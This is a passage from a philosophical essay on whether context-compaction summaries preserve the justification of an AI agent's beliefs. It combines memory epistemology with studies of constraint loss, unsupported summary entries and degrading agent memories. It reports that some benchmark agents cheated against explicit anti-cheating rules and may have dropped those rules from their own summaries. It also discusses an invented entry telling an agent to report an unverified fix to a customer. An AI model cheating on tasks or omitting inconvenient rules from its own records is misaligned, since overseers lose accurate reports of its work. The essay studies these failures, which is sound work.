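A separate extractor did much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy any constraints into a list, and add the list to the summary. The lists contained 90 to 95 per cent of the constraints, depending on the setting. The team also gave a model questions with two options, only one of which respected the constraint. The model chose that option about 54 per cent of the time with an ordinary summary, little better than chance, and 93 to 96 per cent of the time with the list added. A similar list of warnings could help with entry (c),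 but an extractor that reads only the user's messages would miss a warning in a file or a tool output.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on longer tasks in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Agents had to rebuild command-line programs that they could run, without seeing the source code. The first message contained three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. Unlike in the systems that Min and Chen describe, the summary also replaced the user's task message, so a rule survived only if the compressor included it. The compaction prompt contained an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

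On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Once a summary had lost a rule, nothing in the later context restated it. Across all compactions, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked an average of 0.51 rules, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73. Some of the increase over successive compactions may therefore reflect which models compacted most often.

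Some of these agents began to cheat before the first compaction, so losing the rules does not explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating might instead lead to the loss of the rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little incentive to write it down. If that happens, the agent would clearly be at fault for what is missing from its summary.

The group also studied 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them as judged by one model, and 75.5 per cent as judged by another. Summaries omitted 6 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of the exclusions, which tell the agent what not to do or touch. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can often work out what it is building from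 its own files, but those files seldom record what the user told it not to do.

Saving the full history to disk before each compaction did not improve task scores over ordinary self-summary. On a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.24 with the saved history and 0.38 without it. The comparison did not measure whether agents recovered lost rules. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because an agent has to suspect that a rule is missing before it will look for it.

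### Why one study found 17 per cent and the other 81

Wang and colleagues mostly tested open models with fairly small context windows, while the real sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The choice of model clearly matters. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model in CONPACT, kept between 6.7 and 98 per cent of constraints, depending on the conditions.

Retention also depends on the length of the history and where the constraint appears in it. When Wang and colleagues shortened the tool-use histories to 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90 per cent. Most compressors did better when the constraint came near the end. CONPACT's standard version puts it at the beginning, but a real user may give a constraint shortly before a compaction.

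Another difference is that the researchers inserted CONPACT's constraints into conversations that then continued as if nobody had mentioned them, whereas an agent in a real session can respond to a constraint and repeat it later. This cannot explain most of the gap, because CONPACT also includes 126 constraints that occurred naturally in descriptions of software problems that agents then worked on, and no compressor kept more than 28.6 per cent of those.

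The studies also counted different things. Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as one that can be removed without changing the task's main goal. More than a third of the 269 constraints in the real sessions were feature requirements, which are part of the goal and which summaries nearly always kept. Without these, retention in the real sessions falls from 81 to about 74 per cent. Most of the gap remains, so the most likely explanation is a combination of better models and easier histories. Neither team ran the other's compressors on its own histories, which would be needed to separate these two causes.

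### How much is the absence of a warning worth?

These rates bear on Lackey's point about careful believers. The agent can accept entry (c) on the strength of its general carefulness only if its compressor usually passes on warnings. Let $q$ be the proportion of claims in the history that came with a warning, and $d$ the proportion of those warnings that the compressor drops. If the compressor is equally likely to keep a claim with or without a warning, the probability that an entry with no warning originally had one is

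$$\frac{qd}{1-q+qd}$$

Suppose that one claim in five originally came with a warning, and the agent reads a claim in its summary that has none. If the compressor drops warnings as often as the summaries of real sessions lost exclusions (37 per cent), the probability that the claim once had a warning is about 8 per cent. If it drops them as often as the compressors in CONPACT lost constraints (83 per cent), the probability is about 17 per cent. The agent would have put it at 20 per cent without looking at the summary, so in the second case the absence of a warning is almost no evidence that there never was one.

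An agent that knew this would have a new reason to doubt any entry without a warning, at least before taking an irreversible action. Its designers could state that reason in the fixed prompt, where the compressor cannot drop it. Lackey and Senor could both accept that this reason counts against entry (c), because the agent would still have it when it relied on the entry.

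## Can a summary justify a belief the agent never held before?

Entry (d) in the invented summary, "Failures cluster after midnight", is a conclusion the agent had not drawn from its logs before the compaction. Entry (f), "Next, tell the customer the fault is fixed", is also new, and nothing in the history supports it. If a belief can be justified from memory only when it was justified before, the agent has no warrant from memory for either entry. That requirement seems too strict for (d).

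Besides using the cases of Arthur and Nora, Lackey argues from the fact that people take in more than they form beliefs about. Suppose a driver who is worrying about a meeting sees some roadworks but forms no belief about them. That evening a friend asks whether the council has started digging up the road, and she recalls the scene and says yes. Her belief seems justified, and she formed it from memory. But the no-generation claim, as Lackey states it, requires her to have held the belief earlier with justification, and she did not hold it at all.

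Senor grants that memory can produce new justified beliefs in this way, but he points out that the belief is new. Unlike Nora, who held her belief throughout, the driver had no old belief that could gain justification.

### A new belief or new justification?

The driver formed her belief in the evening, but she may have had the justification for it since the morning. Philosophers call this *propositional justification*, which a person has when her situation supports believing something, whether or not she believes it. If she then forms the belief on that basis, the belief itself is justified.

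Miyazono and Tooming (2023), in *On the Putative Epistemic Generativity of Memory and Imagination*, use this distinction to restate the no-generation claim. Their version amounts to this:

> If S is justified from memory in believing that *p* at $t_2$, this is because S already had prima facie propositional justification for believing that *p* at an earlier time $t_1$, from a source other than memory.

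The driver's case doesn't count against this version, because seeing the roadworks gave her the justification. Jordi Fernández, whose analysis Miyazono and Tooming follow here, is a generativist, but he thinks Lackey's case shows only that memory can generate beliefs. The driver formed her belief later, from memory, only because she wasn't paying attention when she saw the roadworks. If she had been, the same sight would have justified the same belief on the spot.

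Preservationists who give this answer have to admit that a belief can be justified from memory without ever having been justified before, so Lackey was right about the formula she attacked. The revised claim is still useful because it identifies where the support came from. It also allows for entry (d), provided that the logs supported the conclusion before the compressor wrote it down.

It can be hard to say which beliefs a person's earlier situation already supported. A child might remember what a church looked like and realise years later, after learning what a buttress is, that the church had buttresses, which she could not have believed at the time. Tooming and Miyazono, in *Prospects for epistemic generationism about memory*, discuss cases of this kind, which they take from Boyle. They answer that a new concept enables a person to use her reasons but is not itself one of them. On that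 answer, seeing the church justified her later belief, and learning the concept only enabled her to form it.

### Memory that adds content

Later generativists rely on psychology. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists generally gave up the picture of memory as a storehouse during the twentieth century. Michaelian (2011), in *Generative memory*, draws out the consequences for justification. He takes from the psychologists Alba and Hasher a list of what happens when someone forms a memory:

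- Selection picks out some of the incoming material.
- Abstraction keeps the meaning of a message and drops its wording.
- Interpretation brings in what the person already knows.
- Integration combines the results into a single trace.

Interpretation adds content, whereas selection and abstraction only remove it. Recall can add more, because the person again combines the trace with general knowledge. In *boundary extension*, for example, people remember more of a scene than the photograph they saw showed. Michaelian argues that memory ordinarily works this way, though we notice it only when the added material turns out to be wrong.

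His argument for generativism has three premises.

1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
2. Memory sometimes produces a belief whose content it did not receive from perception, reasoning or any other source.
3. The processes that add this content are reliable.
4. Therefore memory sometimes justifies a belief whose content it produced itself.

This goes further than Lackey, for whom memory generates a new belief from content it had already stored. Michaelian calls her position moderate and his own radical. But he holds that remembered content may not go "too far beyond" the trace, or the trace too far beyond the original experience. He thinks nobody can draw this line precisely. If memory adds a great deal, the person only seems to remember, even if what she comes up with is true.

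The third premise needs defending because a process that makes things up sounds unreliable. Michaelian appeals to *source monitoring*, in which the memory system infers where a memory's content came from. For instance, memories of perceived events tend to contain more visual detail than memories of imagined ones, so detail is a fairly good sign that the event happened. This sign is sometimes misleading, and people then remember imagined events as if they had happened.

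Miyazono and Tooming accept that memory adds content but deny that this gives it the power to justify beliefs. They argue that either the added content is not justified at all, or the person was already in a position to justify it by other means.

In one of their examples of the first kind, Naomi went to a dance with Richard and a masquerade with Tom. Her memory mixes the two evenings, and she comes to believe that she was at the dance with Tom. Her memory generated this belief, but nothing supports it. In their example of the second kind, Naomi walks down a street and sees five tall buildings. She later remembers more than five because of boundary extension. This belief may well be justified, because streets with five tall buildings in view usually have others just out of sight. But Naomi could have drawn that conclusion while she was standing there, so the justification comes from inference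 from what she saw rather than from her memory.

Michaelian could reply that Naomi did not draw the inference. A process in her memory produced the belief, and reliabilists judge a belief by the process that actually produced it. He also treats source monitoring as part of memory, not as a separate judgement the person makes about a memory. The two sides therefore disagree partly about which processes count as memory rather than inference. Senor, who is more sympathetic to the argument from construction, thinks it does not extend to *semantic* memory, memory for facts as opposed to experiences. Most summary entries state facts, so Michaelian's conclusion may not apply to them even if he is right about remembered scenes.

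### Could memory justify what no other source could?

To escape the dilemma, a generativist needs a case in which a memory belief is justified and no other source could have justified it earlier. Tooming and Miyazono believe such cases exist. They rely on experiments by Strickland and Keil (2011), who showed people short videos of a man kicking a ball. Some videos left out the moment his foot touched the ball. The researchers then showed a picture of that moment and asked whether it had been in the video.

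When the video then showed the ball in flight, 74 per cent of people in one experiment and 55 per cent in another wrongly said they had seen the contact. When it showed something irrelevant instead, such as a person walking, the figures were 51 and 28 per cent. Later work by Kominsky and colleagues (2021) suggests that people fill in the gap when the movement is continuous in space and time, even if the type of object changes.

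According to Tooming and Miyazono, ordinary reasoning cannot use the principle that guides this filling-in. In their example, Naomi scored a goal as a child but fell over after the shot and lost sight of the ball. She now accurately remembers the ball's whole path. If only her memory could use the principle that filled in the part she didn't see, then she had no earlier justification from reasoning, and her memory generated the justification.

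They raise a good objection. Imagination seems to use the same principle, so Naomi could have pictured the ball's flight while she was still on the ground. They answer that imagination is directed at future or merely possible events, and memory at one's own past. This is not very convincing, since a detective can imagine how a burglar got in last night. Naomi's case still shows that a generativist has to find something that memory can draw on and other faculties cannot.

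Fernández, as Miyazono and Tooming report his view, holds that a memory of an experience also represents its own origin. When you remember a red door, your memory represents the door and also represents itself as coming from your having seen it. You could not have been justified in believing this about the memory when you saw the door, because the memory did not yet exist. Miyazono and Tooming accept that if he is right about what memories represent, memory probably does generate justification. A preservationist can answer that the new justification concerns only the memory's origin, and that your justification for believing the door was red still comes from seeing it.

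Such arguments apply less to AI agents. When an agent summarizes its own history, the same model writes the summary with the same history in its context. So if a new entry in the summary is justified, the agent could already have justified it by inference from that history. A separate, more capable model might notice a pattern that the agent could never have found, but the agent would then be learning from another model, which is closer to testimony than to memory.

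### How entries (d) and (f) differ

Suppose the logs record 40 failures, 30 of them after midnight. Reading the logs gave the agent propositional justification for entry (d), and the compressor drew the conclusion. Memory need not have generated any justification here, because the data came from perception, or whatever corresponds to it when an agent reads a tool output, and the rest came from inference.

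The history has to support the conclusion, and the compressor has to reach the conclusion because of that support. If the compressor wrote (d) only because payment systems often fail overnight, the entry is true and the evidence for it was available, but the agent's belief is not based on that evidence. The agent is like someone who has read a sound proof but believes the theorem because he likes how it sounds.

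The inference can also be a bad one. If the agent opened only the log for the hours around midnight, the times of the failures say nothing about the rest of the day. Or suppose that the agent uses (d) to conclude that something happens at midnight to cause the fault. If the company processes 75 per cent of its payments after midnight, then

$$0.75 \times 40 = 30$$

failures are just what we would expect if the hour made no difference. The entry is then accurate as a description of the logs, but it gives no reason to look for a cause at midnight.

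Once the compressor has drawn the conclusion well and the agent has adopted it, (d) is like any other justified belief. The keeping claim can apply to it at the next compaction, so the entry counts as reasoning in the summary where it first appears and may count as memory in later ones. For Michaelian, the compressor might instead count as part of the agent's memory system, and the warrant for (d) would depend on how often the conclusions the compressor adds are true. On both accounts, the warrant depends on how the compressor arrived at (d).

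Entry (f) is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false. A next step can also be reasonable without appearing in the history. If the user had asked the agent to keep the customer informed and the agent had established that the fault was gone, (f) would follow from the task and the facts. But an agent that carries out (f) tells the customer that the fault is fixed, and so treats this as true. Nobody in the example has established this. The tests pass, but they may not cover the fault, and the agent is still looking for the cause. A preservationist has no earlier justification to point to, and on Michaelian's account the content goes much too far beyond what the agent took in.

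### How much of a summary is new reasoning?

Compressors often write entries like (d) and (f) because they are prompted to. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from the official repositories and documentation of widely used agent systems, and 21 of them include instructions to provide decisions or next steps. They had to leave out systems whose prompts are not public, including Claude Code.

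Min and Chen tested such a prompt, OpenClaw's, by running an agent three times on each of 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated applications on a person's behalf, for example to send messages or make payments. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent and the compressor. A separate model, Jev, estimated the probability that each summary entry contained information from an environment output or the previous summary. Min and Chen counted an entry as unsupported if this probability was below 0.5.

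| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open tasks | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

The last two sections contain 15 per cent of the entries but about 61 per cent of the unsupported ones. We should expect roughly this, because no tool output contains the agent's next step.

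An unsupported entry counts as supported once the next summary repeats it, but only 20.5 per cent of the unsupported decisions and open tasks were still in the next summary, and 5.3 per cent remained three summaries later. However, the compressor kept writing new ones, and each summary contained about four, whether it was the first or a much later one.

The figure for pending user requests is weak evidence of invention. Min and Chen did not count the user's task prompt as a source, because the agent can still read it after the compaction. But OpenClaw automatically places the task at the top of this section in every summary, which accounts for 667 of the 1,384 entries, or nearly half. Those entries are well grounded because they repeat what the user asked for.

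The other shares are upper bounds, as Min and Chen state, and may be far too high. To check Jev, language-model annotators used a written protocol to label 300 decisions and open tasks, half from each section. Jev classified only 64.2 per cent of the supported entries as supported. The annotators also judged whether following each entry would break any of the task's checks, with usable results for 298 entries. By that standard, 274 entries were correct, including 92.2 per cent of the supported entries and 90.6 per cent of the unsupported ones.

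Those percentages imply that the sample had 245 supported entries and 53 unsupported ones. The annotators therefore found about 18 per cent unsupported, whereas Jev's rates for the two sections average 44 per cent. The sample contained equal numbers of entries from successful and failed runs, so it does not represent all summaries. Still, it suggests that most of the decisions and open tasks that Jev flagged had a source.

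### Do unsupported entries cause failures?

The agent failed in 44 runs. Min and Chen set aside nine because the benchmark's own solution was faulty, and had annotators trace each of the other 35 back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 runs, that action carried out a specific summary entry. No environment output supported the entry in 22 of those runs, an output contradicted it in three, and the outputs supported it in four.

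In about half of the 29, the compressor changed the meaning of the task when restating it. One user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an open task to send the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for. In five other runs, the summary included an instruction to report a result that nobody had requested.

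These numbers show that the agent acted on what the compressor wrote, but they are weaker evidence that a missing source makes an entry dangerous. The team traced only failures, so we do not know how often agents followed unsupported entries and succeeded. An agent is most likely to act on open tasks, and Jev had already classed 67.7 per cent of those as unsupported, which is not far below 22 out of 29 (76 per cent). Nine of the 35 failures also come from a single type of task. When Min and Chen counted each failure pattern once per type of task, 15 of 19 cases followed an entry.

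The annotated sample seems to suggest the opposite, since 19 of its 24 incorrect entries had support. This may be partly because the two analyses counted support differently. In the sample, an entry counted as supported if the previous summary contained it, whereas in the study of failures only environment outputs counted. A mistake that the compressor made in the first summary and repeated in the second would therefore count as supported in the sample but not in the study of failures.

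Chen and colleagues attributed roughly 90 per cent of compaction failures to omissions, which leaves about a tenth for summaries that add or change something. In one example of the latter, similar to the film titles, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone, but the summary described the task as removing the function everywhere, and the code broke. Their agents used smaller open models on coding and web-browsing tasks, where a forgotten detail can be hard to find again. In AppWorld, the agent can often query the application again, which may be why omissions mattered less there. The two teams also classified failures differently, so neither figure gives a general rate.

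### Deleting the entries that have no source

Min and Chen propose a remedy that doesn't change the agent or the compressor. After each compaction, the system splits the summary into entries and searches the tool outputs for passages relevant to each. Jev scores all the entries, and the system deletes those that score below 0.5 and keeps the rest word for word. The agent then reads the shortened summary, and the compressor starts from it next time.

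They tested this on 168 AppWorld tasks and on 95 tasks from OfficeBench, which involves documents, spreadsheets and email. They measured reliability as the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three of its runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, reliability rose from 64.3 to 73.2 per cent on AppWorld and from 68.4 to 73.7 per cent on OfficeBench. With MiniMax-M3, it rose from 55.4 to 62.5 per cent on AppWorld and from 74.7 to 76.8 per cent on OfficeBench. This last gain amounts to two more tasks out of 95, and in that setting the average success rate over single runs fell by one percentage point. The best AppWorld result was still below the 78.6 per cent that the same model achieved without compaction.

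One task shows how the deletions help. A user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have changed the meditation answer to no. The summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and in two of three runs the agent deleted the line and failed. Jev gave that summary entry a score of 0.15. Without the entry, the agent went back to the user's words and succeeded every time. The agent also succeeded in one of the three original runs despite the entry, so the entry made the mistake more likely but not certain.

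Deleting entries can also cause harm. On another task, the compressor had correctly noted that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients, but the system removed the note. GPT-5.6 Luna worked out the restriction again from the task, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed in two of its three runs.

Replacing Jev with the model that wrote the summary worked less well. It gave the best result for GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, but in the other three settings reliability fell below that of the unedited summaries. When the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna the same questions five times, it changed its answer on 8.6 per cent of entries, compared with 2.1 per cent for Jev. An agent may therefore be a poor judge of which parts of its summary record what happened and which are its own reasoning, even when it can still see the history.

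Some designers warn the agent instead. Hermes, another agent system, puts a notice before each summary telling the agent to "treat it as background reference, NOT as active instructions". This might stop an agent from carrying out entry (f) without thinking, but it wouldn't help with (d), which is already background.

The results come from one compressor and two models. The researchers forced frequent compactions by setting the limit at 4,096 tokens on AppWorld and 2,048 on OfficeBench. Each task had a single instruction, which stayed in view. If a user gives instructions over many messages, compaction removes the earlier ones, and deleting an entry that restates them could remove the only remaining copy.

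A check on sources would probably delete (f) and keep (d), because the midnight failures come from the logs. But it would also keep (d) if the agent had looked only at the logs for the hours around midnight. Writing a summary partly involves new reasoning, and the warrant for what the summary adds depends on how good that reasoning was. Judging the reasoning behind (d) requires comparing it with the logs, and an agent that has no copy of the logs on disk can do this only before compaction removes them.

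## How much support survives when detail is left out?

Entries (d) and (f) add something to the history, but a compressor mostly leaves things out. A true and well-founded entry can still contain far less than the record behind it. Omission usually leaves the agent with less support for its beliefs, but two philosophers have argued that it can also turn an unjustified belief into a justified one.

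### Knowledge from forgetting

Suppose a witness glimpses a getaway car in bad light and comes to believe that it was a blue Peugeot. In such light she gets the colour right 80 per cent of the time and the make 70 per cent of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. Her chance of being right about both is

$$0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$$

A month later she has forgotten the make and believes only that the car was blue. Beliefs with this kind of history are true 80 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for beliefs like her original one, which included the make. If 80 per cent is reliable enough for justification and 56 per cent is not, she seems to have gained a justified belief by forgetting the make.

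*Knowledge From Forgetting* (Bernecker and Grundmann 2019) defends this kind of result. Memory often omits part of what it stores, and the paper concludes that memory can produce justified beliefs, and even knowledge, from unjustified beliefs alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that simplifying a belief can make it more likely to be true, which can make up for how poorly it was first formed. Lackey's Nora kept the same belief but lost a reason to doubt it, whereas the witness had no such reason and the content of her belief changes.

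The simpler belief presumably still counts as a memory on Bernecker's account in *Remembering Memory* (2025), which requires only that what a person remembers be similar to what she originally represented. Bernecker explains similarity in terms of entailment, and "the car was blue" follows from "the car was a blue Peugeot".

The argument also needs a reliabilist premise, roughly that a belief is justified if the whole process behind it, including the forgetting, usually leads to the truth. Ordinary reliabilism is stricter. Frise, in *Reliabilism’s Memory Loss*, sets out its two routes to justification:

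- If a process takes no beliefs as inputs, as basic perception may not, it only has to be reliable.
- If a process works on existing beliefs, it has to yield mostly truths when it starts from truths, and all the beliefs it starts from must be justified.

Memory that trims an old belief is a process of the latter kind. The witness's belief about the blue Peugeot was unjustified, so on ordinary reliabilism, trimming it does not justify the belief that remains. Frise argues that memory sometimes reconstructs a past scene without drawing on any earlier belief. If the witness's memory rebuilt the car from what she saw, and not from what she had concluded, ordinary reliabilism could count her new belief as justified. But its justification would then come from the reconstruction, and her forgetting the make would hardly matter.

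Preservationists can reply that the glimpse supported the weaker claim, "the car was blue", to degree 0.8 from the start. The only thing wrong with the witness's belief was the added detail about the make. On Miyazono and Tooming's version of the no-generation claim, this earlier support is enough to explain why she is justified now.

Bernecker and Grundmann might answer that she never believed the claim about the colour on its own. But she could have inferred it at any time from her belief about the blue Peugeot. Conclusions inferred this way are true 80 per cent of the time, as often as the beliefs that remain after forgetting. If the relaxed premise justifies her remembered belief, it would also have justified the inferred one on the day of the crime. So either the stricter reliabilism is right and forgetting doesn't justify her belief, or the relaxed version is right and she could have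 had the same justification earlier by inference.

This is an objection to the claim that memory is a *source* of justification. It is compatible with the witness being better off with her simpler belief. Similarly, a compressor that keeps only the well-supported part of a shaky claim improves what the agent believes, wherever the justification came from.

The improvement depends on which detail the compressor omits. Dropping half of a conjunction leaves a weaker claim, but dropping a condition leaves a stronger one. If "A if C" means that either C is false or A is true, then

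$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A) \le P(A \text{ if } C)$$

The entry "the script is safe to rerun" is at least as probable as the original if it was shortened from "the script is slow and safe to rerun", but at most as probable if it was shortened from "the script is safe to rerun if the queue is empty". The argument from forgetting covers only the first omission, although both produce the same entry.

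### A summary that loses nothing

An agent usually needs an entry as evidence about something else, such as whether a service is faulty. A very cautious entry may be almost certain to be true yet provide hardly any evidence about the service.

Statisticians call a summary *sufficient* for a question if it keeps everything in the data that bears on that question. Let $F$ be the hypothesis that the service is faulty, $X$ the full history and $M$ the summary. The summary is sufficient for $F$ if, for every history that could have occurred,

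$$P(F \mid M) = P(F \mid X)$$

In words, someone who has only the summary should be exactly as confident of $F$ as someone who has the full history.

In a constructed example, a service fails on 20 per cent of requests if it is faulty and on 5 per cent if it is sound, and each request is independent of the others. Before looking at the log, the agent considers the two possibilities equally likely. The log shows that 3 of 10 requests failed. The odds that the service is faulty are then

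$$\frac{P(F \mid X)}{P(\text{not } F \mid X)} = \frac{0.2^3 \times 0.8^7}{0.05^3 \times 0.95^7} \approx 19.2$$

Odds of about 19 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.95. Which three requests failed doesn't matter, because every order gives the same product. The entry "3 of 10 requests failed" is therefore sufficient, and an agent that reads it should still put the probability at 0.95, even if the log was thousands of tokens long.

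"At least one request failed" is also true. A faulty service fails at least once in ten requests 89 per cent of the time, and a sound one 40 per cent of the time, so the odds that the service is faulty are now only about 2.2 to 1, a probability of 0.69. A check on sources like Min and Chen's should keep this entry because it follows from the log, but it does not measure how much support for other claims the compressor has discarded.

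### When the summary contains only a verdict

Compressors often write conclusions instead of counts. Suppose the summary contains only "The service is faulty", and that the compressor writes this if and only if the log makes the probability greater than 0.9. The probability depends on the number of failures:

| Failures in 10 requests | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the service is faulty | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

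The compressor therefore writes the verdict whenever it finds three or more failures. This happens with 32.2 per cent of faulty services and 1.15 per cent of sound ones, so a reader who knows the rule should conclude that

$$P(F \mid M) = \frac{0.322}{0.322 + 0.0115} \approx 0.97$$

The reader is more confident than the agent that saw the log, though neither has made a mistake. The reader doesn't know how many requests failed, so they have to average over all the logs that would have led to the same verdict. Some of those logs contain four or more failures and support the verdict more strongly than the actual log does. If six requests had failed, the same average would have left the reader less confident than the agent. Over many services the reader's confidence is right, because 97 per cent of the services that receive this verdict are faulty.

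This is consistent with Senor's principle that a belief's justification can't rise while memory merely keeps it, because the reader hasn't kept the original justification. Its confidence comes from new evidence, which is that a writer with a known rule wrote this sentence. This fits the view that a summary is present evidence. An agent that retained its belief from the log should still be 95 per cent confident.

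Now suppose that the compressor is less careful. Besides writing the verdict whenever the log passes the threshold, it writes it in 5 per cent of the cases that do not pass. Of faulty services, 35.6 per cent now receive the verdict, and of sound ones 6.1 per cent:

$$P(F \mid M) = \frac{0.356}{0.356 + 0.061} \approx 0.85$$

A small error rate does this much damage because most logs do not pass. Only about one in six contains three or more failures, so wrongly passing just 5 per cent of the others produces a fifth of all passing verdicts. If the compressor wrongly passed 20 per cent of the logs with fewer failures, a passing verdict would leave the reader at 0.69, no better off than with "at least one request failed".

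The summary's wording and the log of three failures are the same in all these cases. The warrant an agent draws from a verdict can therefore be stronger or weaker than the warrant its earlier self had, depending on how reliably the compressor writes such verdicts. If the agent wrongly assumes that the compressor is careful, it will be too confident by 12 percentage points. When an agent summarizes its own history, the same model wrote the verdict, but this doesn't help much unless the model can still tell what threshold it used.

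To measure the compressor's reliability, an engineer would have to decide which entries to count. A process that produces a belief belongs to many types at once, and reliabilism doesn't specify which type's reliability matters. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Frise discusses it in connection with memory. For this entry, the relevant type might be everything the compressor writes, its decisions, or only its verdicts about services. The choice matters because Min and Chen's classifier flagged decisions as unsupported far more often than it flagged exact identifiers.

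Recording the count removes most of the problem, because the reader can apply its own threshold and only has to trust the compressor to copy two numbers correctly.

### Sufficient for which question?

The summary "3 of 10 requests failed" is enough to decide whether the service was faulty throughout or sound throughout. Suppose the agent then learns that someone updated the service after the seventh request, and wonders whether the update caused the fault. It now has to decide whether the service was faulty from the beginning, or sound for the first seven requests and faulty for the last three.

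If the three failures were the last three requests, the full log favours the update by about 3.3 to 1. The count alone favours a fault from the beginning by about 4.2 to 1, because it also fits the many logs in which failures occurred earlier. An agent with only the count would draw the wrong conclusion, even though the summary was accurate and kept everything relevant to the earlier question.

The compressor could have avoided this by adding "all at the end", but it wrote the summary before anyone had asked about the update. The agent in Chen and colleagues' example that never went back to "Tom" had a similar problem, since its summary covered the names it still had to check. A summary is sufficient for every question about the history only if someone could reconstruct the whole history from it, which is rarely possible when the summary is a twentieth of the length. So designers can't ask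 for a summary that preserves warrant in general, and must either guess what the agent will need to find out or keep the original.

### What repeated rewriting does

Once a summary replaces "3 of 10 requests failed" with "at least one request failed", no later compaction can restore the count without going back to the evidence. These losses accumulate, as when the rules against cheating disappeared over thirty compactions. Rewriting can also distort what remains.

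*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that keep a written memory of lessons from finished tasks and use it on later ones. Compaction serves a single unfinished task, so the results may not fully apply to it. But in both cases, a model reads its old text and some new experience, then writes a text that replaces the old one.

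The memories usually helped at first and then did harm. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 64 per cent of the time with lessons from 8 earlier examples, but 20 per cent of the time with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. Performance held up when the agent had the raw records of those examples instead. In ScienceWorld, a text-based world of simple science tasks, scores peaked around the twentieth update and then declined up to the hundredth.

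The clearest test used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which a model has to work out a rule from a few examples. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without a memory. The researchers then had it build a memory from the *correct* solutions to the same puzzles, so bad evidence couldn't explain any failure. When the model processed all the solutions in a single update, it continued to solve every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the memory. When it updated the memory after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent by the tenth round. (The paper's abstract gives 54 per cent as the failure rate, but its results section gives that figure as the accuracy.)

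Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory. Its average accuracy was 58.5 per cent without memory, 55.1 per cent after one pass of memory updates and 38.5 per cent after ten. Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved probably inflates the score without memory, but it can't explain the fall between the first and tenth passes, since the model had a memory both times.

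More capable models showed a similar pattern when they could inspect, revise and delete entries as they liked:

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Part of each decline is expected, because a peak is the highest of several noisy scores. Claude Sonnet 5 ended eight points above its score without memory, so its memory still helped. Even so, all four models fell at least ten points from their peaks.

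The researchers identified three ways in which the memories went wrong:

- *Misgrouping.* The model merged lessons from different kinds of problem. In one test with six kinds, it could keep them apart if it was free to store raw examples, though it took 568 examples before its store covered all six. When it had to write lessons after every eight examples, it often mixed them up.
- *Overgeneralisation.* Rewriting removed the conditions under which a lesson held. In a simulated household, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled the agent on tasks where it had to clean the object first.
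- *Overfitting.* After many puzzles of one type, the memory fitted only the particular puzzles it came from. The model still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

Overgeneralisation is the omission that makes a claim broader. The agent had evidence that the lesson worked for one kind of task, but the rewritten lesson also covers tasks for which the agent had no evidence. A preservationist would say that the broader lesson has no warrant to inherit. The argument from forgetting doesn't support the broader lesson either, because that lesson is less likely to be true than the original.

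A further experiment tested which part of the updating lowers accuracy. The model received the same examples in the same order, but the researchers restricted what it could see or change at each update. Accuracy was 43.2 per cent with ordinary rewriting, 50.0 per cent when the model could only add entries, and 70.0 per cent when it also couldn't see the old ones. With raw records and no lessons, it was 76.6 per cent.

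Zhang and colleagues call rewriting in place the most damaging single step. Their figures don't clearly show this, because banning it gained only 6.8 points by itself, whereas hiding the old entries gained a further 20. Banning rewriting did better, at 64.0 per cent, when the model could still delete entries. The figures do show that the first summary of each example loses fairly little, about 6.6 points. Most of the damage arises when later updates build on earlier ones.

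Ordinary compaction has to build on the previous summary, which is the only record of the earlier work. A system could still leave the old entries untouched and have the compressor summarise the new span without seeing them. The summary would then grow at every compaction, and outdated entries, such as a test result from before the latest edit, would stay uncorrected. Zhang and colleagues did not test this approach on an agent mid-task.

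Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that a longer memory just gives the model too much to read. Automatically improving the prompt recovered some of the loss by telling the model to distrust its memory. We would expect this from the example of the careless compressor, since a reader does better when it discounts an unreliable writer but can't recover what the writer left out.

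### When the same history produces different summaries

What an agent has warrant to believe after a compaction also depends on factors unrelated to its evidence, such as when it updates its memory. In the simulated household, memories that a model built up batch by batch scored 17 to 38 points lower than memories it wrote in one pass over the same records. Two agents with the same experience could therefore end up with very different support for their beliefs because their contexts filled up at different times.

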